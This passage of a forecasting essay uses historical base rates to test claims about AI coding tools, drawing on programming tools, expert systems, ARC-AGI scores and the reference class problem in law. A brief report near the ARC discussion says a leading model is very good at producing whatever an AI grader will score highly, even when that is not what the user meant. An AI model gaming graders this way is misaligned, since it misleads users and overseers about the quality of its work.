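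Brooks also argued that the essential part would not shrink. Programmers merge parts that are alike, so the remaining parts all differ, and this makes software complex. Software also has to conform to institutions whose rules follow no general principle, and users keep asking for changes once it works. Customers usually can't say what they want until they have tried a version. Turkovic's present-day example is a request for "a simple e-commerce application", which leaves thousands of decisions open, including how to handle tax, stock and failed payments.

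Brooks quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who called "automatic programming" a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer then had. Parnas argued that a person usually has to specify how to solve the problem, not just the problem itself. Brooks knew of exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines. These work because a few numbers describe the problem, many methods are known, and people have worked out explicit rules for choosing among them. Brooks found it hard even to imagine extending this approach to ordinary software.

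This argument is the best reason to expect AI coding tools to turn out like the earlier tools, because it explains all the cases by a common cause. It is narrower than some people who cite it suppose. Brooks claimed that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in the decade ending in 1996. He expected steady work on many fronts to bring such an improvement eventually, and he made no forecast about how many programmers there would be.

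### Whether current models only translate

The obvious reply to Brooks is that earlier tools translated a specification that a person had already worked out, while AI models also help work it out. A compiler needs complete instructions, and the FORTRAN compiler would stop at a missing comma. A coding agent, a model that can run programs as well as write them, accepts an incomplete request, proposes an approach, tests the result and revises it. Brooks counted specification, design and testing as the hard part of building software, so if models do a good share of that work, the limit he described for earlier tools does not apply to them.

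Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives evidence for this from the company's own engineers' use of its model Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what an answer would look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs. Given little more than some text and access to the computers, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic sells Claude, and another copy of Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so the exact percentage deserves less trust than the rise. In the crash case, nobody told Claude how to find the fault, which is the kind of instruction Parnas thought a person must usually supply.

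Anthropic also says that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue. A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

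Brooks's formula shows why the 70% matters. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the day deciding what to build and 60% on everything else. A tool that did all of the second part would raise output 2.5 times. If it also did 30% of the deciding, 28% of the day's work would be left and output would rise about 3.6 times. To reach ten times, the tool would have to do three quarters of the deciding. These figures for the programmer's day are invented, and a share of decisions isn't a share of hours. But Brooks was right that deciding what to build sets the limit, so the two sides should be measuring how much of the deciding stays with people, which is still an open question.

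The study also bears on the promise that people without programming skill would build software. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached a verified success, backed by evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Across all sessions, people the classifier rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. An accountant who knows the rules a reconciliation must follow can therefore do well without knowing the programming language. The study relied on a model's reading of each transcript, and its data didn't show whether anyone went on to use the code. People who choose to open a coding tool are also not typical of their occupations.

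### Counting the cases

The six older tools can now be compared in one table on three separate outcomes. The first is whether the tool "lasted", meaning that people still use it or others of its kind. The second is whether non-programmers built working software with it, however simple. The third is whether there was a sustained fall in the number of programmers.

| Tool | Lasted | Non-programmers built working software | Programmer employment fell |
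|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN | Yes | Yes, scientists and engineers | No |
| COBOL | Yes | Rarely | No |
| 4GLs | Yes | Yes, reports and small databases | No |
| CASE tools | No | No | No |
| Web page builders | Yes | Yes, simple sites | No |
| No-code platforms | Yes, so far | Yes, simple applications | No |
| **Total** | **5 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **0 of 6** |

The base rate is 83% for the first outcome, 67% for the second and 0% for the third. The same table could lead a skeptic to say that these tools "always fail" and an enthusiast to say that they "always work". Some of the entries are debatable, though no reasonable reading would change the 0%. The scientists who used FORTRAN had to learn it, so counting only tools that required no training would lower the second total to three. Judging FrontPage as a product, rather than as an example of a type of tool, would lower the first total to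 four.

The zero is harder to interpret. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly's explanation is that people wanted much more software as it became cheaper to make. He imagines AI making programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities for useful programs grow twentyfold, so that the world needs twice as many programmers. By the same arithmetic, fivefold growth in opportunities would halve the number needed. O'Reilly, drawing on the economic historian James Bessen, argues that employment begins to fall only when demand is satisfied, and he thinks programming is far from that point.

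The six cases may therefore show mainly that demand for software grew faster than productivity throughout the period. Demand grew partly because hardware prices fell. Brooks noted that computers' performance for their price had improved a millionfold in 30 years, and that no other technology had done anything similar. All six tools arrived during that expansion, so the zeros are closer to one result observed six times than to six independent results. If AI raises productivity faster than any earlier tool did, or if demand grows more slowly, the list gives little guidance. Zero out of six also doesn't mean impossible, so there is the further problem of turning the count into a probability.

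### How the list leaves out successes

Lists like Turkovic's tend to leave out tools that succeeded completely. FORTRAN came with the strongest promise of any tool here, that it would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. It did largely eliminate coding in the 1954 sense, since very few programmers now write machine instructions. But people stopped thinking of compilers as automatic programming once everyone had one, which fits Parnas's remark. Turkovic mentions FORTRAN only in passing, as an example of an early generation of languages. Haldar uses FORTRAN and COBOL as the main precedents for AI coding tools, and describes them as a change that programmers resisted and then accepted.

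The table doesn't record whether each tool came to produce most of the code that professionals had previously written by other means, and omitting the compilers changes how often that appears to have happened. FORTRAN did so at the installations that had a 704, and COBOL eventually did something similar in business, but the other four tools did not. The base rate is two in six with the compilers and zero in four without them, so a skeptic who left them out could wrongly conclude that no tool has ever done this.

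The second effect comes from how people search for examples. A search for tools that failed to replace programmers finds only failures, and the clearest omission is the electronic spreadsheet. Brooks observed in 1986 that people routinely used spreadsheets for work that companies would earlier have had programmers do by writing custom programs, and that many of these users could not write a program. With spreadsheets added to the table, six of the seven tools lasted and non-programmers successfully used five of the seven, but none reduced the number of programmers.

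These effects don't all favor the skeptic, because failures are forgotten too. Most of the automatic programming systems that slowed computers down in the early 1950s appear on nobody's list, and neither do dozens of 4GLs whose vendors closed. People who compare AI with electricity or the internet are also selecting by result, since they leave out technologies that were expected to change the world and didn't. A forecaster could avoid this problem by choosing cases using something known before the outcome. For example, they could take every product advertised in one trade magazine in 1985 as needing no programmers, and then trace what became of each.

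In laktak's forum thread *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, a commenter called txxnano says that the article under discussion cherry-picks the same few examples that everyone now cites as proof that AI will fail to replace programmers. The commenter adds that nobody claimed that Visual Basic, CASE tools or COBOL would replace human intelligence. The first point is right, but the second is less convincing, since Backus recalled that some promoters in the 1950s did claim almost human understanding for their systems. Those systems lacked the abilities their promoters described, though, and we can test the abilities of current models.

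### AI coding in 2026

AI coding tools have reached professional programmers faster than any tool in the table except perhaps FORTRAN. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's finance chief has put the share at "90%-plus". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives the April 2026 figure for Google as 75%, up from 50% the previous fall. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who said that Claude had written all 49 changes he submitted over two days, and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who no longer writes any code.

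These companies build the tools, know them well and have an incentive to use them. Elsewhere the share is lower. In early 2026, the software analytics company DX asked developers at more than 500 organizations how much of their merged code AI had written, and the average answer was about 30%. Amplifying (2026) later looked for the marks that coding agents leave on pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers send for review. In late November, Claude Code's mark appeared on 16.9% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests. That is a minimum, since some ways of merging a change erase the mark. The weekly number of marked requests had risen about a hundredfold since the previous December, to 1.9 million.

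A high share of code written by a tool doesn't by itself predict a fall in jobs. FORTRAN produced more than half of the 704's machine instructions by late 1958, and the number of programmers kept rising. The share measures adoption, and predicting employment also requires knowing how much more programmers produce and how much more software people want. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

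*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events to follow 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gain did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or employment. With coding agents, the delay moved to code review, where reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent more changes back. Brooks's formula predicts such a bottleneck whenever a tool speeds up one part of the work and leaves the rest to people. The bottleneck may not last, because the tools can also review code. Anthropic estimates that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

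The best evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same group of American firms, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. They found no widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 4% after November 2022 even in the most exposed group, compared with 6% overall.

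Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to where each group started, employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the paper's headline figure. The same measure gave 15% with data to July 2025. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

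Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In a summary of the work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the case that interest rates explain it. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't limited to programmers.

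These results don't yet change the zero in the last column of the skeptic's list, but they do suggest a difference from the older cases. COBOL made programming easier to enter, because companies could train newcomers in months and wanted more of them. If AI is behind the payroll figures, it is making exposed occupations harder to enter while experienced workers keep their jobs, and total employment would be slow to reflect this. We can't check whether earlier tools had a similar effect on beginners, because nobody has monthly payroll records by age and occupation for 1960.

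## Checking that a precedent shares the cause: expert systems

We can use the count of programming tools to predict what to expect from AI only if whatever kept programmers employed then still does so now. Brooks's argument was useful because it named a cause that we could look for in a new tool. A single precedent needs the same check even more, because it comes with no base rate.

### A test for analogies

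A feature that two cases share can count for a conclusion, against it, or not at all, so the common habit of judging an analogy by the number of shared features can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars did, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold hinders life, so the extra resemblance makes life on Mars less likely today than it was 3.5 billion years ago.

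In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for a good argument from analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities. In the old case, those similarities must be causally linked to the outcome we want to predict in the new one. And the new case must not have been shown to lack anything essential to the old one. For example, physicists had modeled heat conduction on fluid flow, but Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

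In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha reduced the requirements to two. "Prior association" means that the shared features are clearly connected to the outcome in the old case. "Potential for generalization" means that we have reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and know of no critical difference that would prevent it. Bartha doesn't require the connection to be a cause, since in mathematics it may be a proof. Even in science, people sometimes make good analogies without knowing the cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He could not explain why sharing the twelve properties should mean sharing this one, so he called for an experiment.

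A forecaster can turn this into a test by identifying what produced the outcome in the old case, asking whether that cause is present in the new one, and naming an observation that would show it. In the restaurant example, if the old restaurant lasted 20 years because workers from a factory across the road ate lunch there, whether the factory is still open matters much more than the shared corner. Counting the new restaurant's lunchtime customers would show whether it has the same source of business.

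People who expect AI to stall often cite the expert systems of the 1980s, which also attracted excited press coverage, new companies, heavy corporate spending and specialized hardware. Whether any of these similarities matter depends on why expert systems stalled.

### How a rule-based system works

An expert system has a set of if-then rules, which engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists, and a general program called an inference engine that applies them. Suppose a system checks orders for computers using three rules:

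1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet is full. The first rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The third rule then applies, so the engine adds a cabinet with free slots. Now the second rule applies, and the engine puts the controller in one of those slots. No rule applies any longer, so the engine stops and prints the finished order. The method was attractive because nobody had to write down that sequence of steps, and an engineer could add a fourth rule without rewriting the first three.

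### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics. It had about 500 rules. Because medical evidence is uncertain, each rule carried a weight. One rule held that if an organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there was evidence of strength 0.6 that it was *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.4, MYCIN combined the two:

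0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists, who did not know which recommendations came from the program, rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. Yet doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A consultation could take half an hour of typing because the program had no access to hospital records, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a mistake. These were obstacles to adoption, and most of them don't apply to a chatbot on a doctor's phone.

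MYCIN was also limited in capability, because it had rules about bacteria and drugs but none about what keeps a person alive. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that, for a patient with cholera, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first.

XCON, originally called R1, reached everyday use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, sold its VAX machines in many combinations of parts and had failed to write a conventional program to check the orders. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a system that took a customer's order and produced diagrams of the finished machine. R1 had enough knowledge of the task to build a single acceptable answer directly, whereas most programs of the time explored several possible answers until one proved acceptable.

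According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university teaching notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and DEC estimated that it saved $25 million a year. But Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language to make maintenance easier.

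The small example above shows why the system became harder to maintain as it grew. Suppose DEC releases a tape drive whose controller must go in the first slot, but an older rule puts disk controllers there. If an order includes both devices, both rules apply, and the result depends on which one the engine picks first. Before adding a rule, an engineer had to consider how it might interact with the others, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs never interacted in practice, but nobody could be sure which ones would.

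### Two AI downturns

The stall in expert systems coincided with a crash in the hardware market. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. The market for these machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, the leading maker, followed in 1993. The immediate cause of the crash was that ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same programs for much less money. That could have happened even if expert systems had kept improving. A forecaster who uses the crash as a precedent for today's makers of AI chips should look for customers moving their AI work to cheaper general-purpose computers.

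An earlier downturn came in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The government then cut off most university AI research. People call both episodes "AI winters", but their technical causes differed, and two cases are too few for a base rate. In both, sponsors had expected more than the methods could deliver, which explains why they cut funding but not why the methods fell short.

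### Which causes hold for trained models

Expert systems stalled because people had to write the knowledge down by hand, the rules conflicted as they grew in number, and the systems failed outside their domain.

Developers mostly no longer need to interview specialists and write down each rule by hand. They train a language model on vast amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the text well, and then reward it for solving problems. But a weaker version of the cause remains. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that current reasoning models can automate a domain only if they have enough knowledge of it and if something can check their answers exactly. People still have to collect the knowledge and build the checkers for each domain, which is expensive. A checker is usually much easier to write than a set of rules, though. For example, a program can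 test whether some code sorts a list correctly without being able to sort one itself.

Language models have no exact counterpart to conflict between rules, because training adjusts the whole model at once. The closest problem is that training for one ability can damage another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants, a fault that had seemed to be in the past. If models shared XCON's problem, each release would take longer than the last as developers spent more of their effort on repairs. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, and each scored higher than the one before on the reasoning tests described below. The return of one fault is therefore weak evidence of a general slowdown, though it would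 be worth watching whether such faults become more common.

Failure outside the domain is the cause that skeptics care about most, and it is the one on which the evidence has changed fastest.

### Dreyfus and the "wall"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that programs for playing games, proving theorems and translating languages had each made a promising start and then met unexpected difficulty. Researchers treated these early successes as the first part of a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a tree and reporting progress toward the moon, and later called it the "first-step fallacy".

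The argument rests on Dreyfus's claim that people know which facts matter in a situation because they have bodies, needs and long experience of the world, and that no list of rules could replace this. McCarthy's cholera patient fits the claim well. Any doctor would see without consulting a rule that the patient was losing water, because doctors know what it is for a person to be ill.

Dreyfus had symbolic programs like MYCIN in mind, but he did not think his argument lapsed when AI turned to learning from data. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, judged neural networks more promising than rules, but doubted that a network would generalize from its examples as people do unless it shared human needs and a human-like body. This version of the argument is the one relevant to current models. If it is right, a trained system will do well on tasks like those in its training and badly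 on tasks that are new to it, however easy people find them.

Later critics made similar predictions about neural networks in particular. In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that making models larger would not make them reliable, and that researchers should combine them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, went further, claiming that OpenAI set back progress toward general intelligence by five to ten years by drawing the whole industry into language models, according to Afifi-Sabet (2026) in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

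### Testing the claim on unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet built the first ARC test in 2019 to measure what Dreyfus thought machines would lack. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorizing old ones should not help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. Untrained people take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first test and about five minutes on one from the second.

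ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, has a handful of possible moves, and must discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. The foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them finished. A model's score on a level depends on how many moves it needs compared with a good human player:

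score = (human moves / model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. The test ends a level after about five times the usual human number of moves. Finishing at that limit would score around 4%, so a model with a total below 1% must have left most levels unfinished.

Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The later figures below come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's results table, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects from one move to the next, while an adapter keeps its full earlier reasoning available.

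| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

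If GPT-6.2 Astra finished every level with the same efficiency, its 70.3% score would mean that it needed about 19% more moves than the human players. These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that trained systems fail on simple tasks that are new to them. Some critics were still making that argument when the results came out. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% score "scandalous" for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high on the same setup.

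The July result is a good case for the causal test. GPT-5.6 looked like a modern XCON, excellent at its own work and helpless at a children's game, but OpenAI found a different cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A model that forgets most of what it has worked out after every move will do badly however well it reasons, and engineers can fix that without giving it any knowledge of the game.

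Hand-written help had behaved much more like an expert system. In the spring, the foundation hired researchers to study three of the public games and then write supporting software, called harnesses. With one such harness, from a Duke University team, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The team had written strategies that anticipated the first game but not the second.

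ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own compact set of logical rules for each unfamiliar game, in a shorthand it made up as it went, and needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Open models can work this way too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and record the confirmed and rejected rules in files. These agents scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public contest leaderboard without any training on the test games. Expert systems were therefore probably held back by needing people to write their rules in advance, not by using explicit rules.

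### How much of the improvement is real generality

The climb on ARC-AGI-2 probably overstates what the models learned. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until most real puzzles are familiar. The foundation thinks this happened, intentionally or not. While solving a test puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colors that ARC assigns to its numbers, though the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colors. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so its scores are better evidence of how models handle new tasks.

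Scores just after a benchmark's release mislead in the other direction. The designers look for tasks that are, in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), "easy for humans, hard for AI", so any new version will start with low scores. The 0.5% score in March 2026 showed that people could still find such tasks, but it was poor evidence that models would stay bad at them. Within eight months, models were no longer bad at them.

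The critics were right about part of the mechanism. According to the foundation, models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly on the original 2019 test as of March 2026, despite years of growth in size. Progress came when OpenAI trained models to reason before answering, starting with o1 and o3. A 2022 prediction that larger models of the same kind would not solve such puzzles was therefore largely correct, but it was wrong to conclude that AI would not solve them, because researchers changed the method. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and claims some vindication, taking the rules it makes for itself as support for symbolic methods. A small program by Nicky Case and Nora Danger also supports those methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they report that it uses no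 neural network, searches for short rules that explain each puzzle, and scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, well above o3's 3% but far below current models' scores.

### Failures that remain outside familiar tasks

Some models still behave as Dreyfus would predict. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where Sonnet scores 72.44%. Different setups may account for part of the gap, but letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning only tripled its score, and Sonnet's score is 28 times Inkling's. Skill at static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at games, so a forecaster should check which model a claim about "AI" refers to.

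The strongest models do worse when nothing can check the answer. Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers are verifiable. Mowshowitz's complaint about its successor fits this, since no program can verify exactly what a user intends. He adds that the model is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user meant. Mathematics is the opposite case, because proofs can be checked. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. No model's training data could have included that proof, so being unfamiliar and being uncheckable are separate difficulties, and in late 2026 being uncheckable appears to be the harder one. The expert-systems precedent is therefore most useful now in fields where people must still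 write down what a good answer is.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Leading models will almost certainly score badly at first, because the designers will have chosen tasks that those models do badly on. The first scores will therefore be less informative than how quickly scores rise, and whether they rise without anyone building a checker for that kind of task.

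## Deciding how wide the class should be and combining several

A precedent that passes the causal test is only one case, and a base rate needs a class of cases, so the forecaster has to decide how wide the class should be. An AI coding tool belongs to the class of all commercial software, the smaller class of tools for writing software, and the much smaller class of tools meant to replace programmers. It also belongs to the class of programs that learned to write code from examples. Those programs resemble it most closely, but they are too new for anyone to know how they will turn out.

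A narrow class costs precision. If a share *p* of all restaurants close within a year, the share we observe among *n* of them will typically miss *p* by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When *p* is 30%, the typical error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 restaurants and 14.5 points with 10. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases (Franklin 2010, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*). A wide class, such as ten thousand restaurants from all over the world, would give a very precise rate, but it might not be the rate for this town.

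### Rules for picking one class

Reichenbach thought the obvious solution was to take "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis whose chance of dying we want to know. If we have good records for men of forty and for men of forty with tuberculosis, we use the records for those with the disease.

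*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) sets out Hájek's objections to this rule. We can't always tell which of two classes is narrower. A heavy, dark-haired man belongs to both the class of men over 80 kilograms and the class of men with dark hair, and neither class is narrower than the other. If we keep narrowing, we also end up with a class that contains only the man whose fate we want to predict. The word "reliable" in the rule is meant to prevent this, but Reichenbach didn't say how many cases are enough.

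Salmon's rule is to split a class only by properties that change the rate, such as John Smith's lung cancer, and to use the broadest class that no such property would divide further. This avoids throwing away useful cases. But we have to learn which properties matter from the same records, and when records are few, a property can appear to matter by chance.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who first published his rules in 1961, replaced each rate with an interval. The interval is wide when we know little about a class, and 0% to 100% when we know nothing. Loui's *Computing Reference Classes* describes a computer program based on these rules and explains them with baseball. Suppose the New York Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games. Their next game is at home with a particular pitcher and batter, and we have no record of games that combine all three. The interval for that narrow class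 is 0% to 100%, which contains the interval for home games, so we use the home games. If the narrow class gave 10% to 60% and home games gave 40% to 80%, neither interval would contain the other. Kyburg counts that as a disagreement and uses the narrower class.

Classes that overlap without one containing the other are harder to deal with. If the rate is 40% to 80% in home games and 30% to 70% in games with that batter, we can't use either class. We have to find a third, which usually supports only a weaker conclusion. Kyburg concedes in *Objective Probability* that a simpler version of the system, with exact rates, gives no probability at all in such cases. The dispute over AI coding tools has the same problem. AI may belong to both the class of tools for programmers and the class of technologies that spread to most industries, but neither contains the other, and we don't have a set of finished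 cases that belong to both.

Franklin gives an extreme example. Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose that 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and that we know nothing about Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem unsolved and adds that when two rates conflict so badly, any combination of them is unreliable. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disagrees, arguing that we can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion without data on the overlap. Loui also gives a formula for combining two rates *x* and *y*, which we can write as

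*xy* / (*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*))

For Jones the answer is 50%. This seems sensible, but the formula assumes that the two classes are independent pieces of evidence.

### The heroin on seven flights

In December 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport arrested Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Nigeria after swallowing 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had also smuggled heroin on seven earlier trips. Under federal sentencing rules, the prison term depended on the total quantity, but nobody had seen what he carried on the earlier trips.

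The appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997) describes the estimates that came before the courts. The total in the second row is seven times the other couriers' average load, plus the known load from the last trip.

| Basis for the estimate | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Shonubi's last load, multiplied by eight | 3,419 g |
| Average load of 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at the airport | 3,452 g |
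| Smallest of those loads on the first trip, rising in equal steps to Shonubi's last load | 1,930 g |
| The same, but with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's own model, under three standards of proof | 752 g, 1,964 g or 2,110 g |
| Only the heroin that officers found on Shonubi | 427 g |

A total between 400 and 700 grams meant 78 to 97 months in prison, while 3 to 10 kilograms meant 151 to 188 months. Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and, with an increase because Shonubi had lied at trial, kept the original sentence of 151 months. The appeals court overruled him. It required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi had carried, such as his own drug records or admissions, but the airport data covered 117 other people.

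Moving from Shonubi's own load to the average of the 117 couriers barely changed the estimate, because the average, 432.1 grams, was close to his own. The more important question was whether couriers carry less on their early trips. If they do, the right class for Shonubi's first trip is other couriers' first trips. The experts and the judge didn't have that data, so they improvised. David Schum, a court-appointed expert, put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, thought about the task of swallowing them, and concluded that couriers learn to carry more. Judge Weinstein asked his fellow judges for their impressions.

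The 117 couriers had also all been caught. If officers are more likely to catch couriers with large loads, the average load for all couriers is lower than the average for those caught. Lists of famous technologies have the same selection bias.

Other classes would have given very different totals. Franklin notes that Shonubi worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Toll collectors carry almost no heroin on average, so that class would leave only the 427 grams from his last trip. The appeals court also arrived at 427 grams, but it was deciding what the state may punish rather than what Shonubi probably carried, so a forecaster can't refuse to estimate on the same grounds.

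### Choosing a class by choosing a model

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the law professor Edward Cheng discusses the Shonubi case and proposes a general method for such disputes. He argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model, and illustrates this with a graph of students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a slight curve in the data. A very complicated curve can pass close to every point, but it will predict other students' grades badly because it follows the accidents of these particular students. Statisticians call this overfitting. A class defined by too many traits overfits, and a class defined by too few misses a real pattern.

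Statisticians have criteria for balancing the two errors, and Cheng recommends using one such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities we estimate from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. We prefer the model with the lowest AIC. Splitting one class into two adds one estimated rate, so it lowers the AIC only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

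Suppose 30 of a town's last 100 restaurants closed within a year. Half had owners who had run a restaurant before.

| How we class the restaurants | Closures | *k* | ln *L* | AIC |
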